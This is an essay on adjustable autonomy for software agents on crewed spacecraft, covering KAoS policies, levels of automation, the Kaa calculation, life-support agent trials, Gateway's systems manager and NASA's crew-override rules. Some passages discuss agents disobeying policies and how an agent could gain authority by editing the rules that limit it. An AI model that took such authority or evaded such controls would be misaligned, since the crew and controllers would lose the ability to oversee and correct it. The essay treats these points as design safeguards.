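Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a centralised team can stop functioning if its leader becomes unavailable. Their policies for a missing leader are meant to prevent this, and also cover an appointed leader who is temporarily out of contact. But these policies work only if the software has registered that the leader is missing. If Herman's radio has failed and the directory still lists him as available, Brenda fulfils her duty by sending him a message that he never hears. None of the twelve policies requires him to acknowledge it or her to try someone else if he doesn't.

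Losing Herman, the leader, halfway through is just as bad. The rover would deliver Benny and report to Herman, who couldn't hear it, and Albert would never get the request to operate. Anne could drop out much earlier without stopping the rescue, because once she has sent her three requests, the others have the whole plan and notify one another.

The independent team gives the lead to the first capable member to register, who may not be the best one. It also relies on the directory, so an astronaut who could talk to her teammates but couldn't reach the directory couldn't register as leader.

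It can also be harder to say who was at fault. Suppose Benny needed both the rover and the surgeon, and neither volunteered. Neither could have saved him by volunteering alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this a responsibility gap, a bad outcome for which no individual is responsible, meaning that no individual could have prevented it. Their example is two factories that each dump enough pollutant into a river to kill the fish.

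An investigator could still divide up the blame. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) represents a team's plan as a set of equations and uses them to calculate which agents caused a failure and how responsible each one is. A computer can do this efficiently for many kinds of team plan. That would help an inquiry after the mission, but it wouldn't make anyone answer Brenda's call.

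### What the demonstration left out

All eight teams rescued Benny, but this was almost certain because Van Diggelen and colleagues gave the agents a scenario in which every action worked. Each of the seven agents was a simple Java program whose actions appeared as a screen animation. Albert was outside at the start, yet neither printed sequence has a step in which he returns to the habitat to operate. The runs show that the policies produce a sensible order of events in each team, but not which team would save more lives.

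The team left plan failure and replanning for future work. That is a large omission because the full MECA scenario depends on a plan failing. In Neerincx and colleagues' version, the software advises Benny and Brenda to start walking while a rover comes to meet them. Benny faints earlier than predicted, so Brenda, the software and the rover have to find another way to pick him up.

The twelve policies would handle a failed action badly, because they require members to report when a requested action is finished but not when it has failed. If the rover broke down on the way, Herman would go on waiting for its report. In a team whose members pass the work on, the leader gets no reports of completed steps until the end. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest adding policies that require the leader to monitor the plan and members to report failures.

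There was also only one emergency. Tamminga and Hindriks show that two groups that share a member can have conflicting duties. If both field parties needed the same rover at once, each could have a duty to use it. Ranking crew safety above everything else wouldn't resolve the conflict, because both duties would concern crew safety.

Neerincx and colleagues did test other parts of MECA with 11 participants, who played the roles in a virtual Mars landscape while an experimenter secretly performed most of the software's functions. Six thought the support was sufficient. Submarine operators, who stood in for astronauts because they too work in isolation, liked the idea but found this version too rigid. *Situated cognitive engineering for crew support in space* (Neerincx, 2010) describes such prototypes as "only" tools for refining the project's requirements, which numbered 167 by then.

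### Policies that agents apply to themselves

In the robot trials on the ground, an enforcement layer intercepted movements before they happened. The MECA agents had no such layer. Their own Java code queried the guard for the policies that applied, then ran the actions the guard required and skipped those it forbade. A fault in that code could have caused an agent to fail to follow the policies.

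Three students, de Rijk, Senster and ten Thije, later connected KAoS to the Brahms simulator. In *Modelling MECA scenarios using Brahms and KAoS* (2009), they write that "KAoS does not force agents to obey policies". KAoS works out which policies apply and what they imply, and the agent then chooses whether to comply. The students defend this as a way to preserve the agents' autonomy, in the researchers' sense of the word. Smets and colleagues used the connection for a simulation in which actors could disobey.

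Engineers could close part of the gap by routing all messages through trusted software, which could block a forbidden request from Herman to the whole team. But six of the twelve policies require an action, such as notifying a teammate, and blocking messages can't enforce those. For some of these, the software could send the message itself. For example, Brenda's suit could report Benny's failure automatically, so the alarm wouldn't depend on her having time to send it.

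The gap is wider with real astronauts, because a guard can't run inside a person. Software can remind Albert that he should operate and tell the others that he hasn't started, but it can't make him operate.

Agents should be allowed to break some policies. Harmon, DeLoach and Robby (2008) separate law policies, which agents must always follow, from guidance policies, which they need not, and point out that human organisations often suspend their policies to achieve their goals. The ban on asking the whole team for help is a good candidate for a guidance policy. It keeps the radio quiet and makes clear who has which job, but if Albert doesn't answer, Herman should be free to ask everyone.

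## Who decides how much the software may do, and when can that change?

Researchers use the term "adjustable autonomy" for changing, during operation, how much a software agent may do without a person's approval. Suspending a policy in the middle of a rescue is one example, since it changes what the team's members, including software agents, may do. "Autonomy" here means freedom from outside control, not independence from Earth.

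An astronaut might let a robot tidy a module alone overnight, then require it to ask before each movement once the crew is awake. Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues, in *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications*, expect agents to work for increasingly long periods with only occasional supervision, and people to step in when something unexpected happens. They want policies that hand work to the software when that helps but leave the final decisions to people.

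### What can change, and who may change it

Tasks are the simplest to adjust. An astronaut can take over one job, such as changing a filter, and leave the rest to the agent. People can also change the agent's permissions, such as by letting a robot enter another module for the night, or its obligations, such as by no longer requiring it to ask before each movement.

An agent that may run the water system unattended for a year has far more freedom than one that may do so for a day, even if both can operate the same valves. More general orders also give an agent more freedom. A rover told to drive ten metres has little to decide, but one told to look for layered rock must choose a route, an instrument and when to stop. People can also adjust when the agent should interrupt them, for instance by letting it wake someone for a pressure alarm but not for a full data disk.

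The crew know most about what is going on in the cabin, but they are busy and aren't policy specialists. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore wanted to hide the policy tools from astronauts, who would just give the robot advice while software created and deleted policies in the background. This would be easy to use, but if an astronaut cleaning up a spill told the robot to stay out, the software might record a permanent ban. That ban could keep the robot away from a smoke alarm a month later. The software should at least repeat the new rule back to the astronaut and give it an expiry time.

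Controllers on the ground have more people and more time to think, but when the spacecraft is at Mars, their permission may apply to a situation that ended 22 minutes ago. They would need to attach conditions, such as allowing the software to vent a tank until 14:00 only if nobody is in the airlock.

The agent may be the first to detect that its sensors are failing, so a sensible rule would let it give up authority but never take more. Giving up authority can still do harm, for example if a robot arm stops halfway through a job while an astronaut is holding the other end of the object. The remaining option is a separate component that adjusts the agent from outside, which both KAoS and a NASA life-support project tried.

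Some limits should stay fixed. The crew must always be able to take control, which NASA's human-rating rules require in some form. Nobody should be able to lift a rule that prevents a catastrophic event, such as a ban on opening both doors of an airlock at once, just to save time. The rules on who may adjust what also need protection, or an agent could gain authority by changing them. In KAoS, an operator could give all these policies the highest level of importance and let other components write policies only at lower levels. An agent that loses its permission to act should also keep observing and reporting, because whoever takes over will need its data.

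### A level for each function

The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised a well-known ten-level scale of how much a computer does. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a set of choices, at level 3 it narrows them down, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores people.

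A single number for a whole spacecraft would be an average over very different jobs. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski point out in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* that the scale mixes the question of who makes the decision (levels 2 to 4) with the question of how the computer carries it out (levels 5 to 9). Their team at NASA's Johnson Space Center was designing software to manage the flight of the Orbital Space Plane, a crew vehicle that NASA planned in the early 2000s and never built. They wanted to choose a level for each function before anyone wrote the software.

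They sorted functions into four types taken from a military model of decision-making. Observing means gathering data, orienting means working out what the data mean and what the options are, deciding means ranking those options, and acting means carrying one out. Each type has its own scale of eight levels. The levels for acting are as follows.

| Level | Who carries out the action | When a person can stop the computer |
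|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a person | The computer takes no part |
| 2 | A person, with the computer as a backup | The person is already in charge |
| 3 | The computer, once a person approves | Before it acts |
| 4 | The computer, after a fixed waiting time | During the wait |
| 5 | The computer, after a wait that depends on the situation | During the wait |
| 6 | The computer, which then informs people | After it has acted |
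| 7 | The computer, which informs people only if the situation calls for it | After it has acted |
| 8 | The computer alone | Never |

The practical effect of a level depends on where the person is. When Mars is farthest from Earth, a ten-minute wait at level 4 gives an astronaut time to veto the action but is too short for Houston, which learns of the countdown 22 minutes after it starts. Stopping the computer after it has acted also does little good if no one can undo the action. The crew can reopen a valve, for example, but can't reverse the firing of a launch abort tower's motor.

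One system can have different levels for different actions. In a cabin leak, for instance, software might act at level 6 to close the valves that lead overboard, but only at level 3 to close a hatch, after an astronaut confirms that everyone is on the right side of it. With one level for the whole pressure system, engineers would have to either make the valves close more slowly or let the software shut hatches on its own.

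To choose the levels, designers, programmers and operators fill in a questionnaire about each function. The one for deciding has 35 questions, and the answers produce two limits. The first is the highest level at which people would trust the function, and the second is the level with the best ratio of costs to benefits. The team then takes the lower one:

level = min(trust limit, cost–benefit limit).

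If trust sets a lower limit on automation than cost does, engineers can build to the level people trust or try to raise that level with test projects and training. If cost sets the lower limit, automating further would waste money, however much people trusted the result.

Besides people's feelings, the trust questions cover how well designers can foresee every situation, whether the same inputs always produce the same output, and how well a person must understand the function to know when to override it. In one example, an engine will shut down in 20 seconds, and the software ranks Morón in Spain as the best emergency landing site. A person who allows for the remaining thrust can see that Zaragoza is better, but the software doesn't switch to Zaragoza until the engine stops. A function that needs this much interpretation should get a lower level. A separate question is whether the function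 needs an override, and a "yes" caps the level.

In trial runs, ascent functions scored as more automated than those for other phases of flight, and deciding scored as the least automated type. Proud and colleagues had expected these results, but the match is weak support for the method because the people who answered the questions presumably expected them too. The team also hadn't calibrated the scoring, so a 5 from the questionnaire didn't necessarily match a 5 on the scale. This version divided work between people and computers, but not between the crew and the ground.

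*Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* (2009) describes a later NASA tool that builds on this idea and covers both autonomy and automation. It also describes a way to prototype more automated rendezvous for the vehicle that became Orion.

Nobody filling in a questionnaire years before launch can know whether an astronaut will be asleep when a particular question comes up. The level of autonomy the questionnaire gives is probably best used as an upper limit, with other software adjusting the agent's freedom below it during the flight.

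### Kaa and the price of asking

Bradshaw's group built a component of this kind for KAoS, called Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy). Kaa compares the possible changes to an agent's freedom, including no change at all, and picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. It calculates this with an influence diagram, a graph that links the choices in a decision to the uncertain facts and the values that affect it. If a change is worthwhile, Kaa makes it.

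Besides changing permissions, Kaa can add or remove an obligation, look for a way to give the agent a capability it lacks, or change the situation so that more actions become possible. For example, a robot blocked by a closed hatch may already have permission to enter the next module and only need someone to open the hatch.

An invented case shows how the calculation works. Software that watches a water recycler has to decide whether an alarm is a real fault or a bad sensor. It is right 95 per cent of the time. An astronaut looking at the same data is right 99 per cent of the time. A wrong decision costs 10, in units that could stand for hours of repair work. If the software acts alone, the average cost is

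0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

If the software asks the astronaut, the expected loss from errors is only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, but the delay adds to it. During a docking, when the crew are busy and slow to answer, the delay might add 2, for a total of 2.1, so Kaa should permit the software to act without asking. On a quiet afternoon the delay might add only 0.2, for a total of 0.3, so Kaa should oblige the software to ask.

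In general, asking is worthwhile when

(p_crew − p_software) × L > D,

where the two p's are the chances of being right, L is the cost of an error and D is the cost of the delay. The left side here is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, so the software should ask whenever the delay costs less than 0.4. If an error cost 100, the threshold would be 4, and the software should ask even during the docking.

Whether the software should ask first also depends on how likely it is to get a reply. Suppose it asks, waits, and then acts alone if it hears nothing, and that waiting adds a loss of 0.2. If q is the chance of a reply, the expected loss from asking is 0.2 + 0.1q + 0.5(1 − q). This is less than 0.5, the expected loss from acting alone immediately, only when q is above one half. The software should therefore go ahead without asking on a quiet afternoon when the crew are probably asleep.

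Software that is right about 95 per cent of alarms on average may be much less reliable on some of them. Suppose it is always right about nine alarms in ten and has an even chance of being right about the tenth. If it can recognise the difficult alarms, and the astronaut is as good at those as at the others, it should ask about them even during the docking, because acting on one has an expected loss of 5 and asking has an expected loss of 2.1. Asking only about those alarms would bring the average loss to 0.21 per alarm, less than half that of always acting. Kaa could not make this distinction if it had only the software's average accuracy.

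The crew's 99 per cent accuracy isn't fixed either. If the software asks so often that the astronauts approve whatever it proposes, they will be right only as often as the software is, which is 95 per cent of the time. Asking then causes delay without preventing any errors.

Expected utility is least helpful for decisions that could endanger the crew. If engineers assign an astronaut's death any finite penalty, Kaa may accept a small risk of death to avoid enough small delays. If they make the penalty infinite, every option with any risk of death scores equally badly, and Kaa can't choose between them. Kaa is therefore better suited to choosing between asking and acting when both are tolerably safe, with fixed policies to rule out options that aren't.

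### Seventy-four days with the wheat

In the autumn of 1997, engineers at Johnson Space Center put a software agent in charge of the gases for a chamber of wheat. The agent sent the wheat carbon dioxide exhaled by the crew, who lived in a separate chamber, and returned the wheat's oxygen to them. It ran day and night for 74 days, according to Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues in *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space*.

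For part of the test, the agent also had to supply oxygen to an incinerator that burned solid waste every fourth day. Before each burn, the agent stored oxygen for about a day instead of giving it to the crew, and afterwards the wheat used the carbon dioxide from the burn. Every 21 days, people replanted a quarter of the crop to keep the oxygen supply steady.

The agent's software had three layers. A planner scheduled activities that needed resources or coordination, a sequencer chose the procedure for the situation, and fast control loops ran the equipment. If a command failed, any layer could try to fix the problem, for example by choosing another procedure or making a new plan. After the test, the same design ran a water recovery system continuously for more than a year.

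People spent six to eight hours a week calibrating sensors and archiving data, plus six hours on each incineration and three on each harvest. In weeks with incinerations, they worked about 18 to 20 hours in total, while the agent ran for all 168 hours of the week. Schreckenghost and colleagues say that agents like this significantly reduce people's workload, but they don't report how long the same work would take by hand.

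Engineers had so little to do that they supervised the agent from their offices between other jobs. Much of what they learned was about how people and the agent could work on the same equipment without interfering with each other. For example, calibrating the oxygen analyser makes the sensor send high readings. If the agent acted on those readings, it would extract oxygen and lower the level in the chamber below the acceptable limit.

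During work on a sensor, it is better to take that sensor offline and limit what the agent may do, while the agent goes on monitoring everything else. Schreckenghost and colleagues advise against switching the agent off because that complicates the return to full automatic control.

The agent also has to know what people are doing. It can track commands they give through a computer, but it can't easily tell when somebody has turned a valve by hand. It may have to infer this from valve-position data or the person's location, or ask.

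The group then built a system that gives each person a software assistant, which includes a service for handling requests to take control. When someone asks to run a procedure by hand, the service works out which subsystems the procedure will affect and makes sure that only one person at a time commands them. If there is no conflict, it reconfigures the control agent so that it won't interfere with the procedure. If there is a conflict, it denies the request and shows which parts of the system are in conflict, but the person can override the denial in an emergency. Once the person releases control, the service returns the agent to its former state.

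Restoring the agent's former state is a good default when handing back control, but that state may no longer suit the equipment. During the 1997 test, the engineers discovered a flow controller with its signals reversed, so that 1 meant no flow. They wrote a workaround into the control procedure instead of reinstalling the part. If somebody later installed a new controller correctly and handed back control, an agent in its former state would shut off the flow instead of starting it. The handover should therefore include a check of what has changed.

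These tests are good evidence that an agent can run life support for months with part-time help, but weaker evidence about handovers in space, because the engineers had no radio delay and could walk over to the equipment. The group was still evaluating the software assistants when it described them.

### Taking back control

An engineer who spends seven hours a week on a system will know less about its present state than one who runs it all day. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that people will have to catch up quickly on situations they have had little to do with for hours or days. Yet they also say that a well-designed system maximises "neglect time", the time between a person's interactions with it. A system with a long neglect time may leave its operator badly prepared when it fails.

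Schreckenghost and colleagues propose that software record important events and summarise them for whoever takes over. Their software assistants choose how to deliver each notice based on the person's role and availability and the urgency of the news. The team also recommends making notices more insistent if a situation gets worse and alerting a backup person if the first can't respond, which would have helped Brenda when Herman's radio failed. They want daily performance summaries too, because filters clog and sensors drift too slowly for any single event to show it. These measures help people find out what happened, but they don't maintain people's skill at running the system by hand. To keep that skill, people would need to practise by taking control regularly when nothing is wrong.

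Another objection is that people get control back at the worst moment, because the software handles the easy problems and hands over the hard ones, often several at once. Bradshaw and colleagues propose a collaboration manager, a program that watches the whole plan, looks for failures that are becoming more likely, and starts replanning with a person's help. Engineers could also have the agent hand over one function at a time and keep doing the routine work. Neither measure helps much in a sudden failure. The agent then needs a safe state it can hold while the crew read the summary, and in some emergencies, such as a fast leak, there isn't one.

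Moving the limits on an agent can also make it unpredictable. In the invented case, Kaa changes its answer when the cost of delay crosses 0.4. If the cost wavered around that figure, the software might ask about one alarm and act alone on the next, and the astronauts couldn't know which to expect. Engineers could reduce this by separating the thresholds, so that the software starts asking when the cost falls below 0.3 and stops only when it rises above 0.5. The less efficient choice would then add at most 0.1 to the cost of each alarm, a small loss for software the crew can predict. Kaa should also tell the crew about each change.

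Bradshaw and colleagues planned to test predictability by comparing what people expect an agent to do with what it actually does. They also planned to give operators extra work and measure how their performance changed. Both tests seem well chosen, and a crew would want the results before letting software change its own limits in flight.

### Gateway's vehicle systems manager

NASA faced many of these questions in designing Gateway, a small station that would orbit the Moon and spend much of its time empty. *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) describes the station's central software, the Vehicle Systems Manager, which would run the station's timeline, allocate resources such as power, respond to faults and operate the vehicle.

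The design has a strict hierarchy. Software in each module and system handles what it can locally and passes information to the manager, which reasons about the station as a whole. Anderson and Badger explain that distributing the reasoning can make a system more complex, and that a hierarchy controls the flow of information and decisions. The hierarchy should also prevent two programs from giving a module contradictory commands.

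People remain above the hierarchy. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) calls the manager the highest-level control software on the station, but gives its role as assisting ground controllers and the crew. In practice, the division of authority would change with the circumstances:

| Situation | Who can decide |
|---|---|
| Crew aboard, contact with Earth | Crew and ground, with the manager's help |
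| Crew aboard, no contact | Crew, with the manager's help |
| No crew, contact with Earth | Ground, with the manager responding first to urgent faults |
| No crew, no contact | The manager, within limits that people set beforehand |

If an empty station lost its radio link, the software would gain authority without anyone deciding to give it more. A software hierarchy also doesn't settle what happens when the crew and the ground disagree. Flight rules have long named who decides in each situation, and the manager would need the same information in a form it could use.

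NASA planned to extend the manager's authority in stages. The first version would have full fault management but only as much planning as it needed to keep the station safe. The final version would run normal operations for up to 21 days without help from the ground, even when there were faults.

*Integrating Planning, Diagnosis and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* describes an early prototype that combined a planner, fault management and a system that carried out the plans. Its developers tried it on an engine burn that could fail at different times and for different reasons, and it detected the failures and made new plans.

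A later paper, *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* (Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, 2026), describes how the planner handles an unexpected loss of contact with Earth by building a complex response out of simpler ones. The team specified the response in data because their schedule left little time to update the flight software. This makes the response easier to change, but anyone who can edit the data can also change what the manager does on its own. NASA would need to control and test those edits as carefully as it does new code.

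The manager has not yet run a station. In March 2026 NASA stopped work on Gateway to focus on a base on the Moon's surface. *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026) reports that the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called the station paused rather than cancelled. In April NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, the station's first living quarters, which had widespread corrosion. NASA's inspector general estimated that Gateway would not have been working before 2032.

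According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026), NASA and Northrop Grumman are now repurposing technology from HALO for three demonstration missions near the Moon's south pole, the first due by 2029. The missions will test power, temperature control, communications and autonomy where equipment has to survive the lunar night.

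## When must the crew be able to override the software?

NASA requires that the crew can usually take back any authority given to software during a mission. NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023), which sets technical requirements for crewed spacecraft, has separate rules for operating the ship's equipment, overriding its high-level software and steering by hand. Each rule has its own exceptions.

### What the rules require

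Under the broadest rule, paragraph 4.4.1, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft and all its subsystems wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort (a forced early return to Earth). The standard's definition of a catastrophic event covers passengers as well as crew, and includes the unplanned loss of a major part of the crewed spacecraft if that could kill or permanently disable anyone.

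The crew can override the software without having a switch for every valve. NASA suggests a throttle that moves all the valves metering propellant into an engine together, because a person probably couldn't work them individually.

Paragraph 4.4.2 requires that the crew be able to manually override "higher level software control and automation", such as software that starts an abort or switches the ship to another mode. This applies only when the transition to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event. "Higher level" refers to software that manages the ship as a whole, so the rule would probably also cover a guard that enforced safety policies across the ship.

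Under paragraph 4.5.1, the crew must be able to manually control the ship's flight path and its attitude (the direction it points). This isn't required during the climb through the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet, if engineers have determined that structural and heating limits cancel out the benefit of manual control. The rocket has to stay so close to its planned path during this climb that a pilot could only copy the guidance computer. The rule also doesn't apply when the crew has no means of steering, such as when a capsule is descending under parachutes.

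According to NASA's explanation, manual control must at least let the crew bypass the automatic guidance and command the flight control system directly, so that they can fly any path the system is capable of. Choosing from a menu of options from the guidance computer isn't enough. For example, a lander that only let the crew pick one of three landing sites wouldn't qualify. The most robust design gives the crew an independent flight control system that still works when the main one has failed.

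To fly the ship by hand, a pilot must be able to tell where it is going, so the standard calls for aids such as displays, video and windows, which engineers must test in a cockpit. The ship must also be easy to fly when everything is working. Test pilots rate this on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, and a crewed spacecraft needs a rating of 1, 2 or 3.

The crew must also be able to command some spacecraft they aren't aboard. When an uncrewed spacecraft approaches theirs, they must at least be able to order it to hold, continue or break away. A crew on the Moon must be able to watch an uncrewed lander come down nearby and send it any command needed to prevent a catastrophe.

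### Which text is in force

The published standard has an approval date of 12 December 2023 on its cover, along with a leftover warning that it is a draft and should not be used yet. NASA does use it, and its software engineering handbook refers engineers to the standard together with NPR 8705.2C, an older directive that covers the certification process. NASA still lists that directive, with an expiry date of 10 July 2025.

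If the two documents conflict, the directive takes precedence, but conflicts should be rare because NASA copied the directive's technical requirements into the standard unchanged. NASA deferred many of its own experts' comments to a later revision, which is meant to align the rules with its Moon-to-Mars plans and commercial partnerships. A separate document, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), applies to missions beyond Earth orbit.

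The manual control rule is older than all of these. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* (2011), a presentation on how the rules developed, gives four successive wordings:

| Year | When the crew must be able to fly by hand |
|---|---|
| 1998 | In all phases of flight |
| 2003 | On ascent, where structural, thermal and performance margins allow |
| 2005 | In all phases, when a person can stay within those margins without killing or permanently disabling anyone |
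| 2008 | In all phases except the atmospheric part of the launch, if the margins there cancel out the benefit |

The presentation describes the rule as relatively unchanged, which is fair for launches, but the 2008 revision changed the rule for landings substantially. Under the 2005 wording, a company could have argued that the rule didn't apply because no person could safely land its ship by hand. The current wording, from 2008, has no such exception for landings, so the company would have to ask NASA for a waiver.

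### Why NASA wants a person able to take over

NASA's standard separately requires that the ship be able to limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously, because it is very difficult to prove, even with testing, that complex software never will. NASA also thinks crews improve a system's performance in many situations, and it treats control of the flight path as fundamental to the crew's survival.

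Manufacturers have long argued that a sufficiently reliable system doesn't need features such as manual control. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, this argument comes up in every programme, and the manual control requirement is one of a few that always cause trouble. NASA responds that nobody can validate the reliability analyses, so it still prescribes some features outright.

Some simple statistics support NASA here. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its landing software fails less often than some rate p. If every test landing succeeds, the number of landings n that it needs is given by

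(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For a failure rate of one in 100, n is about 300, and for one in 1,000, it is about 3,000. No lunar lander will have flown nearly that many times before it carries people. Simulations can provide enough runs, but they only include the faults that somebody thought to model.

### When taking over could kill the crew

The exception in the override rule depends on a prediction made before the flight. NASA makes two groups responsible for it: the programme in charge of the spacecraft, and NASA's Technical Authorities, officials who oversee safety independently and aren't funded by the programme. They decide how to apply the rule and record the decision in the spacecraft's certification plan, which requires documents that serve as the evidence. The standard doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the exception applies, or how good the evidence must be.

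Whether the ship has an override switch is settled before the flight. Engineers could compromise by letting the software disable the switch only at dangerous moments. But faulty software might disable it at the wrong moment, and the switch is there mainly to protect the crew from faulty software.

The word "transition" is also unclear. It could mean only the changeover, when neither the computer nor the pilot might be steering for a few seconds, or the ship might lurch because the hand controller doesn't match the computer's last command. It could also cover whatever the crew do once they have control, including flying badly.

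The difference matters for a guard that prevents both doors of an airlock from opening at once. Switching off the guard harms nobody, but opening both doors afterwards could kill everyone in the cabin. The crew must have an override if only the act of switching off the guard has to be safe, but the designers can leave it out if the consequences have to be safe too.

The narrower reading fits the words better and is probably safer in general. Engineers can often fix a rough changeover, for instance by having the computer match its last command to the pilot's controls before handing over control. The wider reading would let them leave out the override wherever they doubted the crew's flying. The wider reading is more sensible for the airlock, though a mechanical interlock would avoid the question by keeping the ban out of the software.

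Under either reading, the exception considers only the danger of taking over. It leaves out the danger of not taking over. Here is an invented case. Taking manual control late in a landing kills the crew one time in 20. If the crew leave the software in control, the landing fails one time in 1,000 when the software is healthy and one time in two when it is faulty. If f is the chance that the software is faulty, the crew should take over when

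0.5f + 0.001(1 − f) > 0.05,

which is when f is above about one in ten. A designer could cite the one-in-20 risk as grounds for leaving out the switch. But a crew who were certain that the software had failed would be ten times safer with the switch than without it.

The switch can also do harm, because crews make mistakes about the software. Suppose they recognise nine faults out of ten, but also take over needlessly on one in 50 of the landings where nothing is wrong. The overall risk to the crew is then:

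| How often the software is faulty | Deaths of a crew per 1,000 landings, no switch | With a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 landing in 100 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 1 landing in 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The switch halves the risk with the less reliable software but makes the landing more dangerous with the more reliable software, because more than nine in ten takeovers are then mistakes. People who disagree about manual control may therefore only disagree about how reliable the software is. Ruling out the case in the first row of the table would take about 300 perfect landings. Better displays and training would help in both cases by reducing needless takeovers.

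### Automatic aborts

NASA trusts software most during launch. The standard requires the spacecraft to monitor its rocket and start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure. The crew and the ground controllers must each also be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

Only the crew have an explicit power to stop an automatic abort. This power comes from the override rule, which lists abort initiation among its examples. The standard's note on aborts cites the wrong paragraph for this rule, one about emergency equipment, apparently because of a numbering error.

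The crew's ability to switch off the automatic abort is mainly useful before the abort motor fires. If they learned that a sensor was giving false readings, they could disable the abort before those readings triggered it.

The exception is hard to apply to launch emergencies. If the crew blocked an abort and the rocket then exploded, the explosion would have killed them, not the transition to manual control. Read literally, the exception might not apply, in which case the crew would have to be able to block even a fully justified abort. NASA leaves it to the programme and the Technical Authorities to settle this for each vehicle.

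There seems to be no good reason to let the crew block the abort that starts when safety officers destroy their rocket, because blocking it could never help the crew. Some rockets carry explosives so that these officers can destroy one that strays towards a populated area. The spacecraft must start the abort automatically when it receives the destruct command, and the explosion must be delayed long enough for the capsule to get away.

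In other cases a crew might have good reason to stop an abort, because aborts are dangerous too. The standard includes a warning that no abort system can guarantee survival, and NASA doesn't let engineers count an escape from an exploding rocket as protection against the explosion. Abort systems still have a good record. Three crewed launch vehicles, a Space Shuttle and two Soyuz rockets, have failed catastrophically on the pad or during the climb, and both Soyuz crews survived because their abort systems worked.

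A crew with two seconds to decide can't tell a false alarm from a real one. The most important decisions are therefore which readings should trigger an abort, and engineers make those long before launch. They can reduce false alarms by requiring two independent sensors to agree, but this slightly delays the abort when the danger is real.

### When the crew can't act

NASA's rule on autonomous operation, paragraph 4.3.9, requires a ship to operate independently of Earth, but not of its crew. A ship could satisfy the rule's wording even if an astronaut had to press a button every hour to keep the air circulating. In its handbook guidance, NASA also calls for the ship to cope without its crew. A company could argue that it must follow the standard but not the guidance, since NASA reserves the word "shall" for requirements and the rule has no "shall" about an unconscious crew.

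The standard also requires that people, usually in mission control, be able to operate the ship remotely where that would prevent a catastrophe. Near the Moon, remote control could save an unconscious crew from a slow failure. At Mars distance, a command could take 22 minutes to arrive, so the software would have to act without help.

A crew member who is awake but confused is a harder case than one who is unconscious. People short of oxygen often don't realise anything is wrong with them. An astronaut in this state might decide that an oxygen alarm is false and override the software restoring the supply. Under the override rule, the astronaut must be able to do this unless the exception applies.

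Another rule requires the ship to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even after one of its systems has failed. That covers an astronaut who bumps a switch by accident, but not one who is confused and presses it on purpose. The 2003 rules covered any two human errors, including failures to act. The astronauts' own office objected that this requirement had been overbearing on the space station and had done little for safety, and that the extra protection made systems more complicated and prone to other errors. Since 2005 the rule has covered only inadvertent actions.

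The standard has no test of whether an astronaut is fit to override the software, but engineers could add a mild one. After an override of the oxygen supply, the software could ask for confirmation every few minutes and restore the supply if nobody answered. Any answer would leave the astronaut in charge, so the software couldn't use the check to overrule a person who was awake. A confused astronaut might keep confirming, so a second crew member or a controller on the ground would have to notice the confusion.

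The same check wouldn't suit a landing, because the software would have to prompt the pilot every few seconds, distracting them at the worst time. A plan that needs no answer, such as returning to orbit, would be better. The standard already requires a lander to be able to abort its descent and start the crew's return without help from Earth, although this wording again doesn't specify how much the crew must do.

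The standard defines crew as people trained to operate the ship, which excludes passengers. If the whole crew were unconscious, the override would be of no use to the passengers.

Orion's designers also prepared for computer failure. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* describes a survival mode in which the crew could breathe, communicate and control essential power without any computer or network. For an emergency re-entry, the designers planned manual control of the capsule's roll and of the explosive devices it fires during descent. A switch that works without the software protects the crew much better than a touchscreen button that depends on it.

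### What pilots have done in flight

The best-known evidence for manual control comes from Apollo. NASA's Inspector General, the agency's independent auditor, found that the crews used backup manual controls on all six Moon landings, according to *The Mars Tax*, an opinion article in The Space Review.

The commander took manual control in all six Apollo landings, but this doesn't mean that six automatic landings would have failed. Apollo's guidance computer couldn't detect boulders or craters, so the commander had to look out of the window and steer around them while the computer kept the craft steady. A modern lander with sensors that detect hazards has less need of a pilot for this job, though it still needs a way to handle a sensor failure.

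For launches, by contrast, the record weakens the case for requiring a crew override. The Saturn rockets and the Space Shuttle both let the crew steer by hand during ascent, but *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* reports that no crew had ever done so. A Shuttle flight rule prohibited it for the first 90 seconds. That crews never used this ability in decades of launches is a reasonable argument for the exception NASA now allows during ascent.

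A more recent example came in June 2024, when five of the small thrusters on Boeing's Starliner stopped working as it approached the space station on its first flight with a crew. The commander, Barry Wilmore, flew part of the approach by hand. Controllers on the ground then got four of the thrusters working again, and the capsule docked automatically. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap.

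The Starliner case is only partial evidence for manual control. Having a pilot in control was valuable while the automatic system was losing the thrusters it relied on, but the pilot relied on the same thrusters, and people on the ground restored them. A manual control system that bypasses the guidance computer protects the crew from bad guidance, but not from failures in the hardware that manual control also depends on.

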